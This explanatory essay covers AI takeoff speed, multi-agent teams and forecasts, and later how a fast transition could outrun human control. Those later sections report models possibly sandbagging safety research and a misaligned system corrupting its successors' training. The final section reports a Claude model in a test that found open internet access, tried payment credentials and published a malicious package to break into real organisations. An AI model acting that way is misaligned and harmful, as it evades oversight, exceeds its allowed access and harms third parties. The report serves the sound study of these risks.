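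The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models with the same origins. They then used another AI model to identify signs of conversation in the responses. After the researchers adjusted for length, DeepSeek-R1's responses were 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain a question followed by its answer, 21 points more likely to contain a switch to another perspective, and 19 points more likely to contain an attempt to reconcile conflicting views. The differences for QwQ-32B were larger.

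To test whether the conversation improves the reasoning, the researchers altered a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 number puzzles. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. In another experiment, they rewarded two small models only for correct answers in the right format, and the models developed conversational habits even though they weren't rewarded for them. Models first trained on dialogues improved faster early in this reward training than models first trained on monologues.

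Strengthening the pattern doubled accuracy, but weakening it lowered accuracy only to 23.8%, so the conversation contributed little to the puzzles the model could already solve. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its work and backtrack more often, so the benefit may come partly from this checking, with or without anything like a second voice. The AI judge is also imperfect. In transcripts of human debates with the names removed, it matched 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers, but only 69% when there were four.

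Evans and colleagues write that conversation "causally accounts" for the advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks. That claim is too strong, because the altered model played only one arithmetic game, and the evidence from the wider set of problems is only correlational. Even if they are right, the finding could count against a social explosion, because a model that can hold a useful debate with itself has less need of other models.

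### How a team could do more than its members

Genewein and colleagues describe several ways in which a group of human-level systems could become superintelligent. The simplest is to work in parallel, which lets the group read, remember and do more in a day than a single system can, although some of the work will be duplicated. Specialisation could add abilities that a group of identical generalists lacks. A tightly organised group might become a "group agent", such as a fully automated corporation, with aims that differ from those of its members. A looser group could form a market, where agents bid for jobs and computing power and use prices to find the most valuable work without a central plan.

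AI teams would have one large advantage over human organisations, which is that an AI executive could talk directly to every worker. A human chief executive can't talk to 50,000 employees, so they need layers of managers. The AI workers might even be copies of the executive.

A better-organised team may bring only a single gain, so none of this is a feedback loop yet. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* describes a setup where an expensive model, Claude Fable 5, plans the work and a cheaper one, Sonnet 5, carries it out. On a test of web research, the pair reached 96% of Fable 5's performance at 46% of the cost. The same money therefore buys about twice as much work of nearly the same quality, but the extra work does not by itself lead to another saving.

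A loop would require the team to use the resources it saves to improve further, a process Genewein and colleagues call cooperative recursive self-improvement. Suppose specialisation cuts the computing power needed to run a team of 100 agents by 20%, so the same chips can run 125. If each larger team has room for new specialities that save another 20%, the team grows to 156 agents and then to 195. But if each round saves half the percentage of the one before, the team levels off at about 154.

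Even a steady 20% saving per round would produce only exponential growth. For growth to accelerate, the savings would have to get larger or the rounds shorter. The rounds could be very short, since reorganising a team of agents requires no training run or new factory. But Genewein and colleagues note that today's teams gain mostly from working in parallel, and that their specialists are often the same model with different instructions. They leave open whether this loop will ever matter much.

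### When more agents do worse

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups. They gave every set-up the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so the agents in a team had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself.

On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On web browsing, a team whose members talked directly to one another did 9.2% better. But on a planning game in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Agents can pass on only a summary of what they know, and the details they leave out matter in a long chain of steps.

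Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that holds for newer models, teamwork will help less as models improve. But the researchers' formula explains only a little over a third of the variation in the results. A company that wanted faster research could also give a team a much larger budget than one agent could use.

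Other studies also find that larger systems do not always perform better. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested designs with one to seven agents and found that cost rose roughly in line with size, but performance peaked at an intermediate level of complexity. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, 2026) found that the best number of identical agents depends on the task, and that performance declines beyond that number, mainly because coordinating the agents takes effort.

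Having agents vote on an answer helps less when they are copies of one model, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. In some teams, this number cannot rise above a fixed limit, however many agents are added. The limit follows from a standard statistical formula. If the errors of any two agents have a positive correlation ρ, then N agents are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, which approaches 1/ρ as N grows.

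| Agents in the team | Worth, if ρ = 0 | Worth, if ρ = 0.05 | Worth, if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 20 | 5 |

Mixing different models raises the limit on how well a group of AI systems can perform, because the models' errors are less alike. But *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that variety reliably helps only among correct lines of reasoning, since a wider range of wrong ones adds nothing useful.

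This ceiling applies to agents that all answer the same question. A thousand agents that each do a different part of a large job don't have to be independent in this way, but somebody has to divide up the job and make sure the parts fit together.

### Two very large projects in mathematics

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic reports that the agents finished in 11 days, after writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years.

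The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that one of its researchers, Tianyi Peng, had developed with colleagues at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory involved, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could choose a statement that still needed a proof and work on it without following the rest of the project. Each statement had a description in ordinary language, so agents could find and reuse one another's results.

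Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics during the run apart from the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally set priorities or offered encouragement. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false statements early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error that ruined another's planned proof. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three more weeks for a major theorem by Barry Mazur, but the agents finished the part they needed that evening.

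But people had already found the proof, simplified it, built the platform and written the library of checked mathematics that the agents started from. The agents also adapted 106 files from earlier projects. The run therefore shows that a team of agents can carry out an enormous job with a clear goal, but it is weaker evidence of whether the team could choose a good goal.

AI agents at the company Axiom Math translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of computer-checked code. The company was unsure at first whether this would work, because the theorems and definitions build on one another and the agents had to keep every connection intact. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that staff imposed only a loose hierarchy and let the agents find tasks they could work on in parallel.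 One of the company's Lean experts had initially taught the agents what good mathematics looks like.

Checkable work suits large teams because each part has an exact specification, and a computer can test any agent's work against it. The computer rejects a bad proof immediately, before other agents build on it. Agents also need to know only what a theorem states, not how another agent proved it, which avoids much of the loss of detail that hurt the teams in the planning game.

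However, the checker itself has to be sound. The security company Trail of Bits found a bug in Lean that made it accept a false few-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Anthropic had guarded against such faults by running two independent checkers on Claude's proof.

AI research is only partly like this, since gains in efficiency are much easier to check than gains in wider ability. Neither project closed a feedback loop, because the finished proofs make later proofs easier but don't make Claude better at developing AI. The teams are improving quickly, though. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November, 1,000 agents running a newer model reproduced the Fermat proof with general tools and a shared database.

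### Crowds without a common task

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows that a large number of agents may achieve little without such organisation. In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that it had 1.6 million registered agents but 93.5% of posts received no reply. Discussions usually consisted of one prominent agent and commenters who did not respond to one another. On a 0-to-1 scale of how evenly group members take part, Moltbook scored 0.41, compared with 0.69 for people at a conference.

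When researchers put 22 language models into the same arrangements of connected agents, the agents' behaviour depended heavily on the model. Under identical conditions, almost every agent adopted a new norm with some models, and almost none did with others. The researchers still concluded that collective behaviour is limited by the pattern of connections and not by the agents' intelligence, because each arrangement produced almost the same participation score with every model. But they had decided who would talk to whom, so the scores could hardly have differed.

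Moltbook's agents also had no common task, and two thirds of them showed at least one sign of being a coordinated puppet account. The site is good evidence that bringing many agents together does not make them cooperate, but it provides little evidence about how agents would behave as a team assigned a shared task.

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) tested more directly whether a group needs better members or better rules. In one experiment, 16 clues together identified one of 12 possible answers. Four small models each received four clues and copied them into a standard form. A program checked every copy against the original clue and put the valid ones into a shared table, which another small model used to choose the answer. This team was always right. It beat a model almost nine times as large, which worked from the same clues without the rules, by 58 percentage points.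 Without the rules, the clues were never brought together in one place, and the large model's better reasoning could not make up for that.

Rules also helped when several reports repeated the same mistake. Small models that checked each report against the original records beat the larger model by 68 points, while voting and debate only reinforced the error.

The advantage has limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from the rules in three other tests, because it could do the same sorting and checking by itself, while DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a lot. In a simulation with dishonest agents, inspecting 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%. But when inspectors could not recognise a false report, no punishment, however severe, made a difference. These are small, artificial tasks. The real models that Han tested for dishonesty never lied in 2,400 decisions, so the finding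 about inspections comes entirely from simulated liars.

### Controlling a group

Safety tests usually check one model at a time for dangerous abilities. If only a team of models has such an ability, every model in it could pass. Han's small models would have looked harmless next to the large model they beat. A team's ability also depends on the software that connects its members, which a user can change long after the developer finishes testing.

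Mistakes can also spread through a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimated that teams of agents working separately, with nobody checking their results, amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator. Lu and colleagues' simulations suggest that having agents follow the majority could contain some errors. When agents did this in groups of three, a norm that started with 5% of the agents almost died out, but one that started with 15% took over. Following the majority would not help against a flaw that every copy of a model shares, because the majority would have it from the start. Genewein and colleagues also warn that agents could persuade one another in a chain, and that a few compromised agents could mislead the rest.

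Responsibility is also harder to assign. An agent may do its own job correctly without understanding what the whole system is doing. If an automated company causes harm, the fault might lie with the model's developer, the firm that assembled the team of agents, the person who set the team's goal or the way the agents divided the work.

Evans and colleagues propose what they call institutional alignment. Today, developers correct a model's behaviour largely through human feedback. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and think it cannot work for billions of agents. Human societies rely instead on institutions such as courts and markets, which define roles and limit what each role may do. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge and a jury are for, whoever fills those positions. Agents could have similar roles, with people in some of them. Governments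 would also need their own AI systems to check the ones used by companies and by other branches of government. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring system for discrimination.

In the simulated mathematics conference, some agents objected to cheating but could not stop it, which is a good argument for giving agents institutions that can enforce rules. But Han's results suggest that such institutions would work only where somebody can detect violations, and the most worrying behaviour of advanced AI may be the hardest to detect. An AI auditor might also be a copy of the system it audits and miss the same problems. Human institutions took centuries to develop among people of roughly similar ability, while agents may change greatly in a few months.

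The proposal also works only if power is spread widely enough for parties to check one another. Evans and colleagues worry that fear of a single superintelligent mind will lead to policies against "a technology that may never exist". But the thousand agents that reproduced the Fermat proof were copies of one model, working for one company towards one goal. An intelligence explosion driven by a team like that would be social in Evans and colleagues' sense, yet it could concentrate power almost as much as a single mind would.

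## How fast could the transition be?

The speed of a takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, can mean either the calendar time it takes or the pace of progress along the way. The pace is how many years of progress at the pre-takeoff rate happen in one year. Calendar time depends on both the pace and the amount of progress needed. If superintelligence requires 20 years of progress at the pre-takeoff rate, a tenfold pace reaches it in two years. If it requires 100 years, the same pace takes ten years. If it requires only two years, AI gets there in two years without any acceleration.

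Forecasters also measure the transition from different starting points. Some start when AI can do all of a company's coding, and others when it can do all of the research. The end point matters too. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it does so in general, so takeoff could be very fast in one field while the whole transition took many years.

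### The debate before modern language models

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted takeoffs by calendar time. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff unlikely. A one-year takeoff is moderate by his definition but counts as fast in current usage. Nearly all numerical estimates made since 2025 have central values in his moderate class.

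Yudkowsky had debated the same question in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected a local explosion, in which one project finds a few crucial insights and its AI improves itself until it is far ahead of the rest of the world. His main evidence was human evolution. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have much the same design, yet humans went to the Moon. A modest change in a mind might therefore have enormous effects.

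Hanson replied that progress usually consists of many small improvements, which spread as people trade, copy one another and change jobs. He thought a capable AI would need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts, and doubted that one team could produce these faster than everyone else combined. He still expected fast growth. The world economy's doubling time fell from roughly a thousand years in the farming era to about 15 years in the industrial era, and Hanson thought a similar jump could cut it to weeks or months. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about whether one project would get far ahead of the others.

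Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, made the best-known case for a slow takeoff in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with about 3% in recent decades, so even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than the world economy has ever grown.

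Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, somebody will build a slightly worse one that transforms it slightly less. With many companies competing to build and sell these systems, a huge and easy improvement would be unlikely to remain for one project to find. He answered the argument from chimpanzees by pointing out that evolution was not selecting for the ability to invent technology, so easy gains were still available once brains became useful for that purpose. AI developers look for useful abilities directly, so they should find such gains earlier and more gradually.

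### Which predictions can people check now?

The years before full automation have looked more like the world Hanson and Christiano described. Progress has come from large companies with many customers, and competitors have stayed close behind. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, estimated in August 2026 that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the leaders. But a short lead offers less protection when progress is faster. If the leader began to move ten times as fast, a seven-month lead would amount to almost six years of progress at the earlier pace.

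Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about generality. Hanson expected builders to assemble intelligence from many separately developed parts, but one kind of neural network, trained in broadly the same way, now writes programs, proves theorems and holds conversations. Yudkowsky also did slightly better than Christiano at predicting whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. He gave it at least a 16% chance, and Christiano gave it 8%. An OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard in summer 2025. Because Yudkowsky had given this result twice the probability, it should shift the odds between their views by a factor of two in his favor, which is a small update on so large a disagreement.

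Nobody can yet settle Christiano's economic test. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026. If AI companies automate their research while the wider economy still grows at its usual rate, the eventual takeoff could be fast by Christiano's definition, even if AI capability never jumps suddenly. The core question of the old debate, what happens after AI reaches human level, also remains open because no AI has yet matched people in every area.

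### How the AI 2027 forecast arrives at one year

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario of a race towards superintelligence. Its *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) puts the median time from the first "superhuman coder" to superintelligence at about a year. The forecast assumes that the developer's training compute stays fixed, so all the progress must come from software.

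The forecast sets four milestones, with three stages between them:

- A superhuman coder can do the coding of the best human engineer 30 times as fast. Its developer can afford to run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers on 5% of its computing power.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all AI research, including the choice of experiments.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is further above the best human researcher than the best is above the median one. The gap is twice as large when measured in doublings of skill.
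- The forecast ends at superintelligence, which has a similar advantage over the best people at every cognitive task.

For each stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would take without AI help, and how much AI would speed them up at the start and end of the stage. They guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only 5 times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next.

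If the speed-up rises from a to b by a steady percentage for each unit of progress, work that takes people T years without AI takes

calendar time = T × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For the first stage, T is 4, a is 5 and b is 25, so the time is 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) / 1.61, or about 0.4 years. The same calculation for every stage gives these results.

| Stage | Time for people without AI | Speed-up from AI | Calendar time |
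|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 1.9 months |
| Total | 118 years | – | 10.3 months |

Kokotajlo and Lifland ran simulations that also included the uncertainty in each input, and got a median of 13 months.

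The result depends heavily on how far the speed-up keeps rising. If it stopped at 25-fold, the last two stages would take more than four and a half years and the whole transition about five. If it stopped at 5-fold, the transition would take nearly 24 years. How long each stage would take people working without AI is just as uncertain. For the last stage, the 80% range runs from 2.4 years to a million. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the resulting range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

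There is little evidence for the larger speed-ups. The factor of 25 comes mostly from surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations, and the forecast was later updated with a warning that it relies substantially on intuition. By late 2026, the best estimates of AI's actual effect on research at Anthropic were around a factor of two. The forecast concerns much stronger systems, so these estimates don't refute it, but the fastest part of the predicted acceleration remains untested.

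### Why the authors revised it

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the forecast with its more detailed *AI Futures Model*. The new model's median takeoff is slower, but it still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median.

The main change concerns research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and of selecting and interpreting experiments. Once AI has automated coding, a laboratory with limited chips gains little from more code but a great deal from choosing better experiments. In the model, whether improvements in taste alone could keep speeding up research depends on how much better the top researchers' experiments are than the median researcher's, how quickly AI improves at choosing experiments, and how quickly ideas become harder to find.

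In the old forecast, each doubling of AI's speed-up took about 70% as long as the one before. With the new median values, if only taste improves, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, four doublings take about 15 months in the old forecast and 32 months with the new values. Most of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, based on how fast AI had moved through the range of human ability in other skills.

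The uncertainty remains large. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the old forecast. The supply of chips can also grow in the new model, so a takeoff can continue even when taste alone would not sustain it. This makes very long takeoffs less likely as well as very short ones.

Eli Lifland, a co-author, then adjusted the results by judgement. With his inputs, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of fully automated coding and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Those feedback loops are slow, so they affect the three-year figure more.

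The August 2026 revision made the modelled takeoff somewhat slower again, because the AI Futures Project began to simulate the training a model needs before it can benefit from better software. But new evidence on research taste pointed to a faster takeoff. Preliminary tests by P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing between research options in tasks where the answer can be checked, though many choices in real research are harder to check. Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how fast research taste improves.

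Brendan Halstead, another co-author, also gave a 25% chance that steps that must happen in sequence would prevent any takeoff shorter than six months. The model might not include these steps, since real research has many more stages than an equation. He thought that accounting for hardware automation would make takeoffs longer than five years quite unlikely. All of these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

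### Other estimates of speed and size

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model for Forethought starts later, when AI can already do all AI research. It has three main inputs: the immediate speed-up from automation, the returns to research afterwards, and how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimate about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

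Those years include progress from more and better chips, whereas the explosion in the model comes from software alone. If chips and software contributed equally in the past, software would have to improve more than six times as fast as before to pass the three-year mark. A large immediate speed-up could sustain that pace for a while even if the returns to research were below 1. The pace would then fall, though perhaps only after several years' worth of progress.

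The limit on software determines how large the explosion can be. Davidson estimated it by asking various people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, and called the answers especially speculative. He later agreed that the true range was much wider than the one in the simulations, which makes extremely large explosions more plausible.

Chan and colleagues get a faster result using Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the returns to research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. If the returns stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times as fast as it is now within about a year and a half. If the pace rose by a steady percentage throughout, those 18 months would contain about six years of progress at the present rate.

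The starting workforce would also be huge. They estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems. Even if efficiency kept improving only at its current rate, that workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

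This forecast depends mostly on the assumption that nothing else holds research back. When Ho and Whitfill account for computing power, even their highest central estimate falls below 1, in which case the tenfold rise might never come. Whether experiments need to grow with the leading models therefore matters more to the forecast than the difference between returns of 1.2 and 1.9.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

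In 2023, before most of this modelling and before AI agents could do much research, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median respondent gave a 20% chance that explosive technological progress would follow within two years of human-level AI. Answers depended heavily on wording. The combined forecast for human-level AI was 2047 when the question was about machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 when it was about fully automating every occupation.

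*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven of them worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. Their predictions diverged after that point, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

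These counts do not show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who already took the subject seriously were probably more likely to accept. Seven participants came from a search for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews are more useful for showing where informed people start to disagree.

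METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked more precisely how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This would be a threefold acceleration. The median answer was 20% among eight experts in AI forecasting and 8% among ten superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events.

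The forecasters then gave estimates for a scenario in which AI outperformed people at month-long, open-ended research projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%, so most of the disagreement disappeared. AI beating people at day-long research tasks would have been much less informative, because many forecasters already expected it. The groups still disagreed widely about the consequences. Even if progress became ten times as fast, the superforecasters saw much less chance than the experts did of a disaster on the scale of COVID or a sudden change in world energy use, because they expected physical barriers and human intervention to impede such outcomes.

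With only 18 participants, the medians could easily have been different. The threshold is also modest for an intelligence explosion. At three times the pace, six years of progress would take two years, whereas the faster scenarios fit a decade or more of progress into one year.

### How far to trust the forecasters

Todd scored a range of forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as things they had predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months.

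| Prediction | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
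| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an important open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (median researcher, December 2024) | hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |

*AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted. But it underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be making $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was making around $65 billion.

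This record is a good reason to distrust low probabilities based on a general feeling that AI progress will disappoint, perhaps including the superforecasters' 8%. But the fact that forecasters underestimated the current pace is not evidence that the pace will keep rising. Suppose they expect a capability to double every 12 months and it actually doubles every six. After 18 months it is about 2.8 times as high as they expected, even though its doubling time never changed.

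Todd attributes his low forecasts largely to this kind of mistake. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed a pace about halfway between the new trend and the old one. Kokotajlo suggested in the December 2025 revision that companies had caused the speedup by rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing at the same rate once it takes up most of their training compute. Todd also misjudged what test scores meant. On the underlying trend, a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be only a few steps from a high one.

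Fast progress on tests has not yet meant a fast transition in the economy, however, and most of the forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. *AI 2027* has so far done well on the part of its scenario that comes before AI takes over research, but its takeoff forecast depends on speed-ups of 25, 250 and 2,000 times that nobody has observed. Evidence that AI itself is shortening the time between improvements, such as METR's study of Anthropic, bears on those numbers much more directly than a benchmark beaten three years earlier than forecast.

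## How could the transition outrun human control?

People control an AI system if they can see and understand what it is doing, and correct or stop it in time to prevent serious harm. A company that records everything its agents do has little control if nobody understands the records, and diagnosing a problem correctly doesn't help if the damage is already done. These steps take time, so control can weaken simply because AI is changing faster.

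Suppose a company spends eight weeks on a safety review of each new model. If AI progress becomes ten times as fast, AI will advance as much during those eight weeks as it used to in 80 weeks, or about 18 months. By the time the reviewers approve the model, the company may already have a successor that far ahead of it. To keep AI from advancing more during a review than it used to, the reviewers would have to finish in under six days.

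A fast transition would lead to catastrophe only if something else also went wrong, and researchers have proposed several ways that could happen.

### Will safety work keep up?

The simplest argument has two premises. One is that people must solve certain safety problems before AI reaches a given level of ability. The other is that AI speeds up work on AI capabilities more than work on AI safety.

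Suppose AI would reach a dangerous level of capability in five years at the old pace, and the safety problem needs three years of work. If AI makes both capability and safety work ten times as fast, the dangerous level arrives in six months and the solution in less than four months, so the solution still arrives first. But if safety work becomes only four times as fast, the solution takes nine months and arrives three months late. It also takes nine months if the three years include a six-month trial that nobody can shorten, even if everything else speeds up tenfold.

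Ord thinks the second premise probably holds, because technical safety research is only part of what has to keep pace. Companies also need time to deliberate, and society needs time to understand what is happening and respond. Chan and colleagues give an example from biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both largely digital, so defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

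The risk also depends on how much protection today's safety work provides. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that its safeguards would probably prevent other kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to be very dangerous. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its alignment training, which is meant to give a model the intended aims.

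The reviewers also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report, so it did not test the safeguards thoroughly. If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, an intelligence explosion would remove that protection first. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

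### Can AI do the safety research?

AI that speeds up AI research could speed up safety research too, and there is some early evidence for this. Chan and colleagues report that on one AI safety research problem, AI systems working by themselves found better solutions than human experts. AI has also sometimes predicted more accurately than experts which AI research ideas would succeed.

Such successes are most likely where somebody has already defined the problem and found a way to measure progress. An agent can then try a change, check the score and try again, as AlphaEvolve did with matrix multiplication. Researchers have no such score for a fault that appears only when a model is confident that nobody is watching. Methods that work on small models may also fail on the most capable ones.

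AI's judgement about what to try next is still uneven. In Anthropic's test of research decisions, Claude often improved on people's poor choices but seldom on their good ones. Poor judgement would matter less if experiments showed which projects had failed. A laboratory with ten times as many AI safety researchers could then tolerate much wasted work. But some failures in safety research are hard to detect, because a training method that teaches a model to deceive more skilfully may produce the same test score as one that removes deception.

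The AIs doing the research might also be misaligned. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks models may recognise tests more often than researchers realise. A model that recognises a test could "sandbag", or deliberately perform below its ability. In safety research, a misaligned model could do slightly worse work on each of thousands of tasks, which would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary difficulty of research. Anthropic judges that it would probably prevent this kind of sandbagging from causing catastrophic harm.

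AI will therefore probably greatly speed up some safety work, especially finding and fixing faults that people can measure. The first argument is most worrying for the remaining problems, where people would have to do much of the judging at human speed.

### Could a flawed system shape its successors?

AI systems already write training code, produce training data and grade other models' answers. Ord warns that a single misaligned system could use such work to corrupt every later one. For this to happen, four things would have to be true:

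1. The system has aims that its developers did not intend, and these last beyond the task it is working on.
2. It does enough of the work on its successor to influence what the successor learns.
3. Neither people nor other AI systems notice.
4. The influence survives the successor's later training.

The second premise is becoming more likely to hold, although The Indian Express reports that METR found people at Anthropic were still in control of the process. The third also becomes more likely as automation advances. Chan and colleagues point out that people who do less of the research have fewer opportunities to notice problems and may gradually lose the expertise to fix them.

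Even a small chance of failure adds up over many generations of AI models. If each new model has a 2% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that reviewers miss, the chance that at least one of 20 models does so is about 33%. That chance is the same whether the 20 generations take ten years or one. But if they take one year, people have much less time to discover the flaw, and they may have to rely on the flawed systems to look for it.

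Nobody has reported a system that deliberately corrupted its successors in this way, but a similar process could happen without any long-term aim. An agent told to raise the next model's test scores might add training examples that teach that model to exploit faults in the tests. The next model would then be better at finding such faults and might do the same for its own successor. The habit would get stronger even if each model were only trying to complete its task.

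### What models did on the real internet

Some of the best evidence about the first premise comes from accidents. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. It later found a fourth incident. In each test, the model was told to obtain a piece of secret information from a fictional target, and that there was no internet access. But an outside company that built the tests had left the connection open by mistake.

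In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, which required an email address. It first looked for a way to pay for a phone number, trying credentials for online payment services and searching for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

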